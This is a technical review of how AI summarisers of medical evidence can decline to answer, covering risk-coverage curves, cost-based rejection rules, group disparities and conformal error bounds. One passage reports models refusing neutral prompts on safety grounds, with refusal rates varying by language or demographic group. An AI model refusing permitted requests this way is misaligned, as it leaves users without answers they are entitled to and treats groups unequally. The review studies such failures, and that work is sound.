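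If the target is wrong for one input in five, regardless of difficulty, reliability in the example falls from 77% to 63% with one candidate, from 66% to 58% with five and from 62% to 55% with 20. Coverage hardly changes, and with one candidate it rises from 47% to 48%, so a developer who monitored only coverage would not notice the drop in reliability.

In practice, wrong targets are probably more common on hard inputs. When trials conflict or are badly reported, both the generator and the model that sets the target have more chances to make errors, so the real loss could be larger than in this example.

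### Limits measured with imperfect tests

Researchers have measured these limits mostly in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the final answer. Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, generated 32 answers to each of 512 school mathematics problems with a small model that was right about 21% of the time. A perfect checker could find a right answer for 77.2% of the problems. Hou then made the checker less reliable by reversing some of its verdicts at random:

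| Method of choosing | Problems answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Perfect checker | 77.2% |
| Checker with 10% of verdicts reversed | 53.1% |
| Most common answer, no checker | 45.5% |
| Checker with 30% of verdicts reversed | 28.7% |
| Checker with 50% of verdicts reversed | 21.1% |
| Check of the answer's format only | 21.3% |

A checker that was right 90% of the time lost over 40% of the possible improvement, and one that was right 70% of the time did worse than taking the most common answer. The format check was no more useful than a random choice, although it measured a real property. A match test that responds more to confident wording than to the verdict could fail in the same way.

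Random reversals are a mild error because they affect each answer separately. Real judges tend to make the same mistakes. In data that Iyengar analysed, about a third of the wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems were each accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges. Asking more judges therefore helped little. A single judge accepted 50.7% of wrong answers and 93.1% of right ones, while a majority of nine calls to randomly chosen judges accepted 53.4% and 95.5%. On the science questions, where the judges shared fewer mistakes, using nine calls instead of one raised the share of problems answered correctly by 1.2 to 4.8 percentage points.

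Measuring models can be combined by giving more weight to the better ones instead of taking a simple majority. Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, found that the success rates of individual judges and scoring models differed by up to 37.5 percentage points. Weighting them improved results by up to 11.2 points over a plain average, but learning the weights required many answers already marked right or wrong. With labels for only 1% of the data, accuracy fell by 20.1% on average.

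Their own method, Weaver, needs few labels. It estimates each model's accuracy from how often the models agree with one another, and discards the weakest. Using models of at most about 70 billion parameters to choose among answers from Llama 3.3 70B, it reached an average accuracy of 87.7% on reasoning and mathematics tasks. However, it assumes that the models' errors are unrelated once one knows whether an answer is right. When many judges accept the same wrong answers, as in Iyengar's mathematics data, their agreement makes them look more accurate than they are.

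A test's error rates can also change when the generator does. Iyengar examined programs that 17 models had written for a set of coding problems, using a basic set of tests to accept or reject each program and a more thorough set to determine whether it was correct. The basic tests accepted only 1.5% of the wrong programs from the weakest model, Vicuna-7B, but 31% of those from GPT-4o. Stronger models make subtler mistakes, and if the same holds for summaries, error rates measured on an old summariser, or on human writing as with RobotReviewer, may understate how often the test errs on a newer one.

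Difficulty can also change t and f. In experiments by Agrawal and colleagues, the larger checker accepted 86.7% of right answers on the easiest of three problem sets but only 25.0% on the hardest, while accepting at most 5.2% of wrong answers on each set. This kind of failure is safer than the one in the example of easy and hard inputs, where t and f stay fixed. A system with such a checker would often decline on hard inputs, but what it released would be more reliable.

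Even a perfect test can choose a right candidate only if the generator has written one. In *Best-of-Evidence*, Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2026) generated 16 answers to each question in four sets of questions about medical images. The 16 included a right answer for only 61.5% to 82.1% of the questions, depending on the set. On the remaining questions, a system that has to answer will always be wrong, while a cautious one could decline. But if the cautious system's test had a 5% chance of accepting each wrong answer, independently of the others, it would still release a wrong answer more than half the time.

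## What declining costs and what it buys

A system that declines to answer withholds some correct summaries to avoid releasing some wrong ones. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how many of each it withholds and how much worse a misleading summary is than no summary. It also depends on which summaries are withheld, because readers can get a distorted picture of the evidence even when every released summary is correct.

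### The risk-coverage curve

Many systems that can decline to answer give each input a confidence score and release only the answers that reach a threshold. Raising the threshold lowers coverage. Plotting selective risk against coverage for every threshold gives the *risk-coverage curve*.

In the earlier example, the system gets three of the ten folders of trial reports wrong. If the wrong ones rank sixth, ninth and tenth by confidence, the system can answer for the top five without an error. If it answers for six, one is wrong, a risk of 17%. Answering for eight lowers the risk to 12.5%, because the two extra answers are right. At full coverage the risk is 30%.

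*Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) describes the area under this curve as a popular way to reduce it to one number, with smaller values being better. For a finite set of inputs, the area is roughly the average of the selective risks at each level of coverage, which is 0.096 for the ten folders. A perfect ranking, with the three wrong folders last, would give 0.065, and a random one would give 0.30 on average.

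*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) argues that the area weights confident errors too heavily. An error in first place counts at every level of coverage, and at the lowest level it is the only answer, so the risk there is 100%. With ten folders, that single error adds 0.29 to the area, while an error in last place adds 0.01. The paper instead proposes dividing the number of released errors by all the inputs, not just the answered ones. The error in first place then adds 0.10, and the one in last place still adds 0.01. This version is also easy to interpret as the average rate at which someone who submits an input gets a wrong answer without warning.

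Two curves can cross without either number showing it. In translation experiments by Ren and colleagues, their distance score was a better guide than perplexity only when the system declined more than 65% of inputs. Declining that often would be impractical for most services, so a developer should compare the curves over the range of decline rates they plan to use.

### When a stricter threshold lowers risk

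A stricter threshold does not always make the released answers more reliable. Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, give a short proof of when it does. Raising the threshold splits the answers that the system now releases into those that survive and those that it drops. The current selective risk is a weighted average of the error rates in these two sets:

R(current) = w × R(surviving) + (1 − w) × R(dropped)

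where w is the share of answers that survive. If the dropped answers are wrong at least as often as the surviving ones, dropping them can't raise the risk. If they are wrong less often, it must. The scores therefore have to rank errors correctly, with riskier answers lower down. They don't have to be accurate probabilities, so a score of 0.9 need not mean that the answer is right 90% of the time.

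Abdaljalil and colleagues' own results include a case where the ranking fails. Their system uses a language model to split a scientific claim or question into conditions, and a smaller model to check each condition against sentences of evidence. The system's confidence depends on how clearly the evidence supports or contradicts a condition. They tested it with six language models on SciFact, a set of scientific claims, and PubMedQA, a set of medical questions with the answers yes, no and maybe. The table shows the share of released answers that were wrong.

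| Test set and model | All answered | 90% answered | 80% answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact, range over six models | 59.5–60.5% | 54.9–56.1% | 49.6–50.6% |
| PubMedQA, Flan-T5-Large | 44.0% | 45.1% | 46.3% |
| PubMedQA, GPT-4o-mini | 51.5% | 54.2% | 56.0% |
| PubMedQA, GPT-5.2 | 65.0% | 67.5% | 65.6% |

On SciFact, declining helped. On PubMedQA, risk was higher at 90% and 80% coverage than at full coverage for all six models, so the answers that the system dropped first were better than average. Declining therefore gave slightly worse results for someone who wanted answers to four in five questions. Abdaljalil and colleagues nevertheless write that declining reduced error substantially on both datasets, "often halving" it. That may be true at much lower coverage, since the areas under the PubMedQA risk-coverage curves are smaller than the risks at full coverage.

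The six PubMedQA results are also weaker evidence than they look. Every model received the same questions, and the same smaller model checked the evidence each time, so one fault in the scoring could have affected all six.

### A rule with only one setting

The exact-match rule that DeYoung and colleagues used on medical reviews has no threshold to raise, so with a fixed set of candidates it gives only one point on the curve. If the error rate at that point is too high, a developer can't reduce it by accepting lower coverage.

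With a numerical target, the system can measure how far the best candidate is from the target and decline to answer if the distance exceeds a set tolerance. Tightening the tolerance makes the system decline more often, but the summaries it returns match the target more closely.

One way to get a curve from a categorical target is to count the matches. Soudani, Zamani and Hasibi (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning*, do something similar for systems that search for documents while working out an answer. They rerun the system several times with small disturbances, such as a reworded search or an instruction to treat the documents found so far as unhelpful. The confidence score is the share of reruns that reach the original answer. It outperformed existing scores by about 5% on two measures of how well the systems decline to answer, and about three reruns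 did as well as the ten that other methods used.

A cautious summariser could likewise require two, three or more of its five candidates to match. Suppose there are two possible verdicts, the target is right for 80% of inputs, each candidate independently has the right verdict 70% of the time, and the measuring model makes no mistakes.

| Matches required out of five | Coverage | Selective risk |
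|---|---|---|
| 1 (the existing rule) | 96% | 17.3% |
| 2 | 87% | 10.8% |
| 3 | 70% | 4.6% |
| 4 | 43% | 1.4% |
| 5 | 13% | 0.4% |

The existing rule hardly ever declines in this example, and it removes little of the 20% risk that comes from wrong targets. Requiring a majority of the candidates to agree with the target works much better because the candidates then provide a second check on the target. Real candidates resemble one another and share mistakes, so the gain would be smaller in practice. DeYoung and colleagues did not try this, though they could have without generating more text.

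### What the medical systems gained

With five diverse candidates per review, the 13 systems in the medical test declined to answer between 8.8% and 45.0% of the time. Accuracy rose for nine of them, fell for three and stayed the same for one. With ordinary beam search, the 12 systems tested declined between 19.7% and 50.5% of the time, and accuracy rose for all 12, by 3.3 to 9.9 percentage points.

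| System and type of candidates | Declined | Accuracy without declining | Accuracy when released |
|---|---|---|---|
| AceSum, diverse | 8.8% | 55.0% | 57.3% |
| GPT-4, sampled | 45.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% |
| Pegasus, diverse | 35.5% | 71.4% | 67.6% |
| Pegasus, ordinary | 44.7% | 71.4% | 77.4% |
| Longformer, ordinary | 50.5% | 63.1% | 73.0% |

The last column shows the accuracy of the majority vote, not of the text. The results are mixed even if we ignore this difference.

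GPT-4 withheld nearly half of its summaries and was no more accurate on the rest. Its F1 score rose only from 0.628 to 0.653. It fell short, with or without declining, of the 68.6% that a program would score by always writing "no effect".

Pegasus, a summariser that Google released in 2020, did better with ordinary beams. Its percentages fit the development set of 360 reviews, so they can be converted into counts. Without declining, it was right on 257 reviews and wrong on 103. When it could decline, it was right on 154, was wrong on 45 and declined 161. Declining removed 58 wrong summaries and 103 right ones. Withholding 161 summaries at random would have removed about 46 wrong ones and 115 right ones, and would have reached Pegasus's 77.4% accuracy on released summaries less than 1% of the time. Pegasus's declining was therefore selective, but only modestly.

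DeYoung and colleagues also measured how often each system would decline if given a perfect ("oracle") target. GPT-4 would still have declined 41.0% of the time, only four percentage points less than it did without one. The other 12 systems, with diverse candidates, would have declined between 11.9% and 24.7% of the time.

GPT-4's single default summary had the wrong label 36% of the time, yet in 41% of cases none of its five samples had the right one. The five samples seem to have been little more varied than a single sample. Some samples counted as wrong may also have been right, because RobotReviewer often misses an effect. GPT-4's figures may also come from a smaller set of reviews than the others, since no whole number out of 360 gives 36.0% or 41.0%. If so, the gap between the two figures could easily be chance.

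### How cheap silence has to be

Chow's rule, from early work on character recognition, sets the condition for declining to answer. Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, a right one costs nothing and declining costs c. If the best available answer has probability p of being right, releasing it costs 1 − p on average, so the system should decline when 1 − p is at least c. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives the same rule in terms of p: the system should decline when the most probable label has a probability of 1 − c or less.

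If a misleading summary is five times as bad as none, c is 0.2, and the system should release an answer only when it is more than 80% likely to be right. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the exact probability doesn't matter above that threshold, so the system doesn't need to estimate whether it is 88% or 96%.

It does need to know which side of the line each answer is on. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) notes that Chow's rule is optimal only if the system has the true probabilities, which it never does in practice. The match test doesn't estimate a probability at all, so a cautious summariser can't apply the rule review by review. But the same costs can be used to judge a whole system:

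average cost = c × (share declined) + (share released and wrong)

If a wrong summary counts as a loss of 1 and a withheld one as a loss of c, the average loss for Pegasus with ordinary beams is 0.447c + 0.553 × 0.226, or 0.447c + 0.125. Without declining, the average loss is the error rate, 0.286. Declining therefore lowers the average loss only if c is below about 0.36. For GPT-4, the average loss is 0.45c + 0.198 with declining and 0.36 without, which gives the same threshold.

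The two systems have the same break-even value, but their ordinary error rates differ. A system that declines at random breaks even when c equals its ordinary error rate, because that is the share of errors among the summaries it withholds. This rate is 0.36 for GPT-4, so its declining was no better than random. For Pegasus it is 0.286, so the match rule made declining worthwhile at somewhat higher values of c than random declining would.

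The penalty for declining, c, also has a lower limit. A system that never answers incurs a penalty of exactly c, so never answering is the best policy when c is small enough. Pegasus with ordinary beams does better than that only if 0.447c + 0.125 is less than c, which requires c to be above 0.226. The useful range is therefore from 0.226 to 0.36, where a wrong summary is roughly three to four times as bad as none. For GPT-4, both limits are 0.36, so no value of c makes selective declining better than both answering everything and answering nothing. Pegasus with diverse candidates has no useful range either, because the summaries it released were wrong more often than its summaries without declining.

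This is a problem for the original argument for the method, which was that a misleading summary of clinical evidence is much worse than none. If it is ten times as bad, c is 0.1, and a system needs a selective risk below 10% to be useful. No system in the test had a selective risk below 22.6%, so all of them should have published nothing.

One error may also be worse than the other. Abdaljalil and colleagues assume that affirming an unsupported claim is worse than rejecting a supported one. Suppose that wrongly reporting a benefit carries a penalty of 3, wrongly reporting no effect a penalty of 1, and declining a penalty of 0.5. If the chance that the treatment works is p, the average penalty is 3(1 − p) for reporting a benefit and p for reporting no effect. To keep the average penalty lowest, the system should report no effect when p is below 50%, report a benefit when p is above about 83%,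 and decline in between. It would therefore decline in many cases where a benefit was more likely than not.

Abdaljalil and colleagues assign no penalty to declining. On its own, this would make always declining at least as good as any other policy. They avoid that result by comparing systems at fixed levels of coverage, but anyone who has to choose the level still needs a penalty for declining.

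### The summaries that go missing

In the medical test, the system probably declined more often when the treatment worked. DeYoung and colleagues observe that the medical outputs were "biased towards no effect", which makes a match harder to find in those cases. The discussion so far has treated all withheld summaries as alike, so it doesn't account for this difference.

A simple model shows how much this could matter. Suppose the target is always right, and each of five candidates independently gets the label "significant effect" with probability 0.15, whatever the trials found. That is not far-fetched, since RobotReviewer's scores imply that it gave this label to only about 18% of Cochrane's own conclusions. When the true result is significant, the system declines if all five candidates have the other label, which happens 0.85⁵, or 44%, of the time. When the true result is not significant,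 it declines only if all five say "significant", with probability 0.15⁵, or less than one in 10,000. For 1,000 reviews with the same mix as the development set:

| Pooled result | Reviews | Declined | Released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significant | 314 | 139 | 175 |
| Not significant | 686 | 0 | 686 |

The system does very well on the usual measures, with 86% coverage and zero selective risk, because every released summary has the right label. But only 20% of the released summaries report an effect, compared with 31% of the reviews. Someone who browsed the whole collection would therefore conclude that fewer treatments work than the evidence shows, even though no summary would mislead a doctor who looked up a single treatment.

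The distortion gets worse if the candidates resemble one another. If all five always had the same label, the system would decline on 85% of the significant results and 15% of the others, and only 7% of the published summaries would report an effect. DeYoung and colleagues don't report how often their systems declined for each kind of result, so the size of the distortion in their systems is unknown. The model's overall rate of declining, 14%, does fall within the range they found for most systems with an oracle target.

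Declining more often on reviews with significant results also changes what counts as good accuracy. Among the 861 released reviews in the example, always writing "no effect" would be right 80% of the time, compared with 68.6% across all reviews. Part of a rise in accuracy can therefore come from withholding reviews with significant results. This makes Pegasus's 77.4% less impressive, although its F1 also rose, from 0.568 to 0.688. Because F1 gives equal weight to both verdicts, writing "no effect" more often would not by itself have raised it that much.

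The same bias can show up as a difference between medical fields. In the example, a field where half the treatments work would lose 22% of its summaries, and one where a tenth work would lose 4%, although the system treats every significant result alike. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), an audit of when language models refuse requests on safety grounds, deals with a similar problem. Some demographic groups appear more often in its toxic prompts, which distorts the raw differences in refusal rates between groups. After adjusting for this, the audit still found gaps of up to 1.16% in one model and 2.16% in another. An equivalent audit of a summariser would compare significant results in one field with those in another.

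### Groups that gain less than the average

Systems that decline to answer when their confidence is low can still be less accurate for some groups than for others. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, tested this on five sets of photographs, X-rays and text, each containing a misleading clue. For instance, doctors often treat fluid around the lung with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube instead of the fluid. It then fails on patients who have the fluid but no tube, including the untreated patients whom a doctor most needs to find.

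As coverage fell, average accuracy rose on all five sets. The group with the lowest accuracy at the start often did not share in this:

- When the task was to tell hair colour from photographs of celebrities, its accuracy fell as the system declined more.
- On three sets, including the X-rays, its accuracy rose at some levels of coverage and fell at others.
- When the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, its accuracy rose from 65% to 75% as coverage fell to half. The next-worst group rose from 77% to 95%, so the gap between them grew from 12 points to 20.

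Jones and colleagues explain this with the *margin*, which is the model's confidence in its answer, counted as negative when the answer is wrong. Declining removes the answers whose margins are closest to zero. They prove a result for groups whose margins follow a common type of symmetric distribution, which includes the normal curve. As the threshold rises, such a group's accuracy rises steadily if it starts at 50% or more and falls steadily if it starts below 50%.

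Suppose 90% of inputs belong to a group whose margins are normal with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. The other 10% have margins with the same spread but a mean of −0.3. When the system answers every input, its accuracy is 84% on the large group and 38% on the small one, for an average of 80%. If it declines whenever its confidence is below 1, it answers for 52% of the large group but only 34% of the small one. Average accuracy rises to 91%, but accuracy on the small group falls to 29%, a drop that a developer who tracked only the average would miss.

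To test whether the systems were unfair or simply faced harder cases, Jones and colleagues compared them with a baseline that had the same number of right and wrong answers at each threshold, spread at random over the groups. The real systems did worse than this baseline for the worst-off group. The researchers then tried training the model to do well on its worst group instead of on average. After this training, declining raised accuracy for the worst-off group as well as on average, but the method requires someone to label the groups in the training data.

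For a medical summariser, the reviews that found a significant effect could be such a group. RobotReviewer recognised an effect in only an estimated 28% of Cochrane's conclusions from these reviews, well below the 50% line. Adding a confidence threshold to a similar model might make its labels for effective treatments less accurate even as its average accuracy improved. The proof covers only symmetric margins, so we can't be sure this would happen, but the risk is a reason to check accuracy for each group.

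Declining some kinds of text more often than others is not always a fault. Ren and colleagues trained a summarisation system on BBC news and tracked what it declined as they made it decline more often. It declined Reddit stories and chat dialogues first, and still summarised nearly all the news articles from the BBC, CNN and the Daily Mail until it was declining 30% of inputs. The kinds of text it declined first were those with the worst summaries on average, so people who wanted summaries of dialogues lost more of them, but mostly bad ones.

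Declining is harder to defend when it depends on something unrelated to quality. Most of the recent evidence on this concerns models that refuse on safety grounds rather than out of doubt. *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 refused 169 neutral prompts in English and none in Swahili, which suggests it was reacting to particular English words. *VISTA* (2026) tested six models on questions about people in images. Phi-3.5-Vision refused 49.1% of questions about people in the Middle Eastern group and 64.7% about people in the Asian group. Four of the other models refused at most 2.2% for any group, so such gaps are avoidable.

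*Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) points out that evaluations can miss such differences if they remove refusals before scoring the answers. The medical test has the same problem, because its accuracy and F1 scores cover only the summaries a system returned. A developer with access to the meta-analyses could show the difference by reporting coverage separately for significant and non-significant results, which in the example above would be 56% and almost 100%.

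## Setting the threshold so that the error rate is bounded

The error rates so far came from running a system and counting its mistakes. A hospital would rather choose the error rate first, say 5%, and then find a threshold that keeps to it. Conformal methods do this with a calibration set, a collection of past cases with known answers. Their bounds hold for any generator and any way of scoring its summaries, although a poor scoring method makes the system decline more often.

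### From past cases to a release rule

For each past case, the developer needs a *score* and a *label*. The score must be one the system can also compute for new cases, such as the number of candidates that match the target or how close the best candidate comes to it. The developer labels the summary right or wrong by comparing it with the true result.

Suppose there are 99 calibration summaries, and the developer wants no more than 5% of inputs to end with a wrong summary reaching a reader. The rule is to lower the threshold for as long as no more than four wrong calibration summaries score at or above it. Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, give the general formula. With n calibration cases and a limit of α, the threshold λ is the lowest one for which

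n/(n + 1) × L(λ) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ α

where L(λ) is the share of calibration cases that are wrong and score at least λ. With four such cases out of 99, the left side is 4/100 + 1/100, or exactly 5%. The extra 1/(n + 1) allows for the new summary being wrong too. It also means that a 5% limit needs at least 19 calibration cases, because with fewer this term alone is above 5%.

We can see why the rule works by pooling the new summary with the 99 old ones. A summary in this pool is dangerous if it is wrong and at most four other wrong summaries score at least as high. At most five summaries can be dangerous, and the system releases a wrong new summary only if it is dangerous. If the new summary is equally likely to be any of the 100, the chance that it is wrong and released is at most 5 in 100.

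The only assumption this argument makes about the model or the scores is *exchangeability*, which means that every ordering of the 100 cases is equally likely. Drawing the old and new cases at random from the same pool guarantees this. Common practices can break it, such as calibrating on last year's reviews and summarising this year's, replacing the generator after calibration, or tuning the score on the calibration cases.

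The 5% is also an average over all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn, so the true rate for a single set can be higher. If the scores have no ties and the summariser is often wrong, one in 20 calibration sets of 99 cases will give a threshold whose true rate is above 9%. With 999 cases, that figure is about 6%.

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues tested the method on question answering with Google's Gemini Pro. They scored each chosen answer by how many other sampled answers agreed with it, which is close to counting matching candidates. The method kept errors within the limit, but they point out that agreement can't detect a wrong answer given with complete confidence. Such errors still count toward the limit, so the threshold has to rise to compensate.

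### Conformal Alignment, step by step

Gui, Jin and Ren (2024), in *Conformal Alignment*, deal with batches of outputs. By "alignment" they mean that an output meets whatever criterion the user has chosen. For summaries, the procedure would be:

1. Label a set of past summaries right or wrong, and split them at random into a training set and a calibration set.
2. Use the training set to fit a *score predictor*, a small model that estimates how likely a summary is to be right.
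3. Score the calibration summaries and the m new ones, and give each new summary a p-value:

   p = (1 + number of wrong calibration summaries that score at least as high) / (number of calibration summaries + 1)

4. Sort the new p-values from smallest to largest, and find the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most αk/m.
5. Release the k summaries with the smallest p-values and decline the rest. If no k qualifies, decline them all.

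For step 2, Gui and colleagues mostly used logistic regression on simple features, such as how similar 20 sampled answers were to one another. A cautious summariser could add its match score as another feature.

Suppose that, of 99 calibration summaries, 4 are wrong and score at least as high as the new one. Then p = (1 + 4)/(99 + 1) = 5/100. Right summaries that score higher do not affect p. A small p-value means that few wrong calibration summaries scored at least as high as the new one. By the argument about the pile, the chance that a new summary is wrong and has a p-value of t or less is at most t.

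Step 4 is the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which statisticians use when they test many hypotheses at once. Suppose that this summary belongs to a batch of ten and α is 10%:

| Rank | p-value | Limit (αk/m) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 6 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| 7 to 10 | 0.15 or more | 0.07 to 0.10 |

The fifth summary is the last one within its limit, so the system releases the first five, even though the fourth exceeds its own limit. Judging by the calibration set, about 5% of summaries are wrong and score at least as high as the fifth. A batch of ten would contain half of one such summary on average, which is 10% of the five released.

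Whether the system releases a summary therefore depends on the rest of the batch. If the other nine had p-values above 0.10, this one would rank first with a limit of 0.01, and the system would decline all ten.

Gui and colleagues prove that, if the cases are exchangeable, this procedure keeps the *false discovery rate* at or below α. This rate is the expected share of wrong outputs among those released from a batch, where the share is zero if none are released.

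In tests on batches of 500 trivia questions with a 5% error limit, the conformal method released about half of the right answers from LLaMA-2-13B-chat but almost none from OPT-13B, a weaker model. A simpler rule, which released an answer when the model's estimated probability of being right was at least 95%, did not keep to the limit. The conformal method generally needed only a few hundred labelled questions.

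### Three promises that sound alike

A developer who advertises "at most 5% errors, guaranteed" could mean any of these:

- No more than 5% of all inputs lead to a wrong summary being released.
- The share of wrong summaries in a released batch averages no more than 5%.
- The system returns a set of summaries, and at least 95% of such sets contain an acceptable one.

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues make the first promise and Gui and colleagues the second. The two promises are the same for a single document. The share of wrong summaries is then 1 if the system releases a wrong summary and 0 if it releases a right one or declines, so the average share is the probability of releasing a wrong summary. The procedures are also the same, because with m = 1 Benjamini-Hochberg releases the summary if p ≤ α, which is equivalent to the threshold rule of Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues.

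A doctor who looks up one treatment might expect a stronger guarantee. Once a summary has arrived, the doctor's concern is the selective risk, which is the chance that a released summary is wrong. Neither guarantee limits this risk for a single document. For example, the summariser Pegasus was wrong on 28.6% of the medical reviews when it answered them all. If it released a random 35% of its summaries, only 10% of inputs would lead to a wrong one, which meets a 10% limit, but 28.6% of the released summaries would still be wrong.

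The second promise is much more useful for large batches. Bai and Jin (2026), in *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*, note that the expected share of errors in a batch approaches the selective risk as the batch grows. A publisher releasing hundreds of summaries can therefore rely on this promise more than a doctor with one question can. Bai and Jin recommend the first promise when total harm must stay within a fixed limit. With 1,000 inputs and a 5% limit, the expected number of wrong summaries released is at most 50, whether the system releases 100 summaries or 900.

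Bai and Jin also replace the right-or-wrong label with a loss between 0 and 1. This suits numerical targets, because a film summary that misses the critics' average by 0.30 can count as a worse error than one that misses by 0.06. For each new input, their method uses the calibration data to compute an *e-value*, E, a non-negative number for which E × loss averages at most 1. If the system releases a summary only when E is at least 1/α, αE is at least 1 for every release. The average loss from released summaries is therefore no more than the average of αE × loss, which is at most α.

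The third promise comes from *Conformal Language Modeling* (Quach, Fisch and colleagues, 2023). The system samples outputs one at a time, discards any that look poor or too similar to earlier ones, and stops when it is confident enough that the set contains an acceptable output. The calibration set determines the thresholds for quality, similarity and confidence. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of calibration set, a fraction of at least 1 − ε of the output sets contain an acceptable output. Sometimes no setting of the thresholds achieves this, and the system has to reject the task or return something trivial.

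The reader still has to choose from the set. Gui and colleagues tried this method on a question about the name of the brothel in *The Best Little Whorehouse in Texas*, and it returned the right answer, "chicken ranch", along with three versions of "Miss Mona's". More than 40% of the sets in that experiment contained at least four different answers.

The third promise can be useless for a summary that must report a yes-or-no aggregate. If a set has one summary in which the drug works and another in which it doesn't, the set will always contain the right verdict but give the doctor no information. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) avoids this problem by drawing a single output and bounding its expected loss, with an option to abstain. Other conformal methods remove doubtful sentences and release the rest.

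### Bounding the error rate of released answers

Some of the newest work tries to bound the selective risk directly. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, argue that this is more useful than bounding "released and wrong", because users can see for themselves whether the system answered. They start from Bayes' rule:

P(right, given released) = P(released, given right) × P(right) / P(released)

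The calibration set gives a lower bound for the first factor and an upper bound for the denominator. For P(right), Xu and colleagues use the model's accuracy on the calibration set as if it were the true accuracy, so the result is a reasonable estimate rather than a strict guarantee. For example, if 60 of 100 calibration answers are right but the true accuracy is 52%, their lower bound is about 15% too high.

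Their score measures how much the layers thought to store facts change the model's internal representation of the text as it answers, on the theory that answers based on real knowledge involve larger changes. Across six sets of questions, 75.0% of released answers were right on average, more than with any other score they tried. A quarter were still wrong, so better scores are needed as well as better bounds.

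In *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, Dong and Shinnou (2026) count the errors among the calibration answers that each possible threshold would release, and calculate an upper confidence limit for the true error rate. They choose the most permissive threshold whose limit is at most α. To allow for trying K thresholds, they let each limit fail with probability at most δ/K. With probability at least 1 − δ, the system either has a selective risk of at most α or reports that it can't find a valid threshold.

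This is much closer to what the doctor wants, but it needs more data. To certify a 5% error rate with 95% confidence at a single threshold, an exact binomial limit needs at least 59 released calibration answers with no errors among them. A simpler limit based on Hoeffding's inequality needs 600. In tests on trivia questions, the Hoeffding version found no valid threshold at 5% for six of the seven models, in any of 100 random splits of the data. The exact version did better, as these four models show:

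| Model | Error rate when answering everything | Splits with no valid threshold at 5% | Coverage at 5% | Coverage at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 16.9% | 99 of 100 | 30% | 57% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16.3% | 34 of 100 | 24% | 52% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.5% | 0 | 72% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 8.8% | 0 | 62% | 99.9% |

The coverage and error rates are averages over only the splits that had a valid threshold, which can make a weak system look better than it is. On a set of common-sense questions, Vicuna-13B had a valid threshold at 5% in only 14 of 100 splits, and its error rate in those averaged 5.5%. When valid thresholds are this rare, they tend to come from calibration sets that happened to contain few errors.

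The proof also requires the developer to fix the list of thresholds in advance. Dong and Shinnou's printed algorithm instead tries every score in the calibration set as a threshold and does not divide δ by the number of attempts, so the proof does not strictly cover it.

Calibration can't make a weak summariser good. With ordinary beam search, Pegasus released 199 medical summaries, of which 45 were wrong by DeYoung and colleagues' measure. The exact upper limit on its error rate, with 95% confidence, is about 28%. A developer could honestly promise to stay within that limit, but few hospitals would want such a system.

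### Whose idea of "wrong"

All these bounds depend on the labels in the calibration set. Gui and colleagues label a trivia answer correct if it shares enough words with the reference answer. When asked for the club where Sally Bowles works in the film *Cabaret*, the model answered "Kit Kat Klub", but the reference was "KitKat", so the answer was labelled wrong. The system released the answer, and it counted as an error.

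Labels that are too lenient are more dangerous than labels that are too strict, which, as here, only make the system more cautious than it needs to be. Gui and colleagues also tested their method on chest X-ray reports, using CheXbert, a program that marks which of 14 kinds of finding a report mentions as present. They counted a generated report as right if at least 12 of the 14 marks agreed with those for the radiologist's own report, so a report that missed a collapsed lung but agreed on everything else would pass with 13. They acknowledge that CheXbert's scores can differ from human evaluation and suggest using human labels instead.

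Kontogeorgis, Krezer and colleagues (2026) collected such labels in *A Clinical Evaluation of Conformal Prediction for Chest Radiograph Report Generation*. They had MedGemma, a medical model with 27 billion parameters, write ten reports for each of 293 X-ray studies, one study per patient. Two radiologists then checked the 970 reports from 97 of the studies against the images rather than the original reports. For each of 12 kinds of finding, they recorded whether it was relevant and whether the report had it correct, incorrect or missing. A report was acceptable if every relevant finding was correct, and 39.4% of the reports were acceptable.

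The team compared these judgements with 14 automatic scores, averaging over the ten reports for each study. A rank correlation of 1 means that a score put the studies in the same order as the radiologists did, and 0 means no relation.

| Automatic score | Correlation with radiologists | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GREEN | 0.700 | 0.562 to 0.798 |
| RadCliQ-v1 | 0.479 | 0.295 to 0.630 |
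| BERTScore | 0.467 | 0.282 to 0.624 |
| BLEU (word overlap) | 0.273 | 0.060 to 0.461 |
| CheXbert | −0.126 | −0.339 to 0.093 |

CheXbert, which earlier conformal studies had used to define a good report, showed no positive association with the radiologists' judgements. Kontogeorgis and colleagues give two reasons. CheXbert treats the original report as the truth, but the radiologists found 30 of the 97 original reports unacceptable. It also weights every disagreement equally, so missing a collapsed lung counts no more than inventing a minor bone change. GREEN counts clinically significant errors and discounts the others, which probably explains its lead.

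Even GREEN's 0.700 may overstate its value for choosing among candidates. Averaging over ten reports shows whether a score distinguishes studies with mostly good reports from studies with mostly bad ones, but picking one of ten reports on the same X-ray requires a score that distinguishes among those ten.

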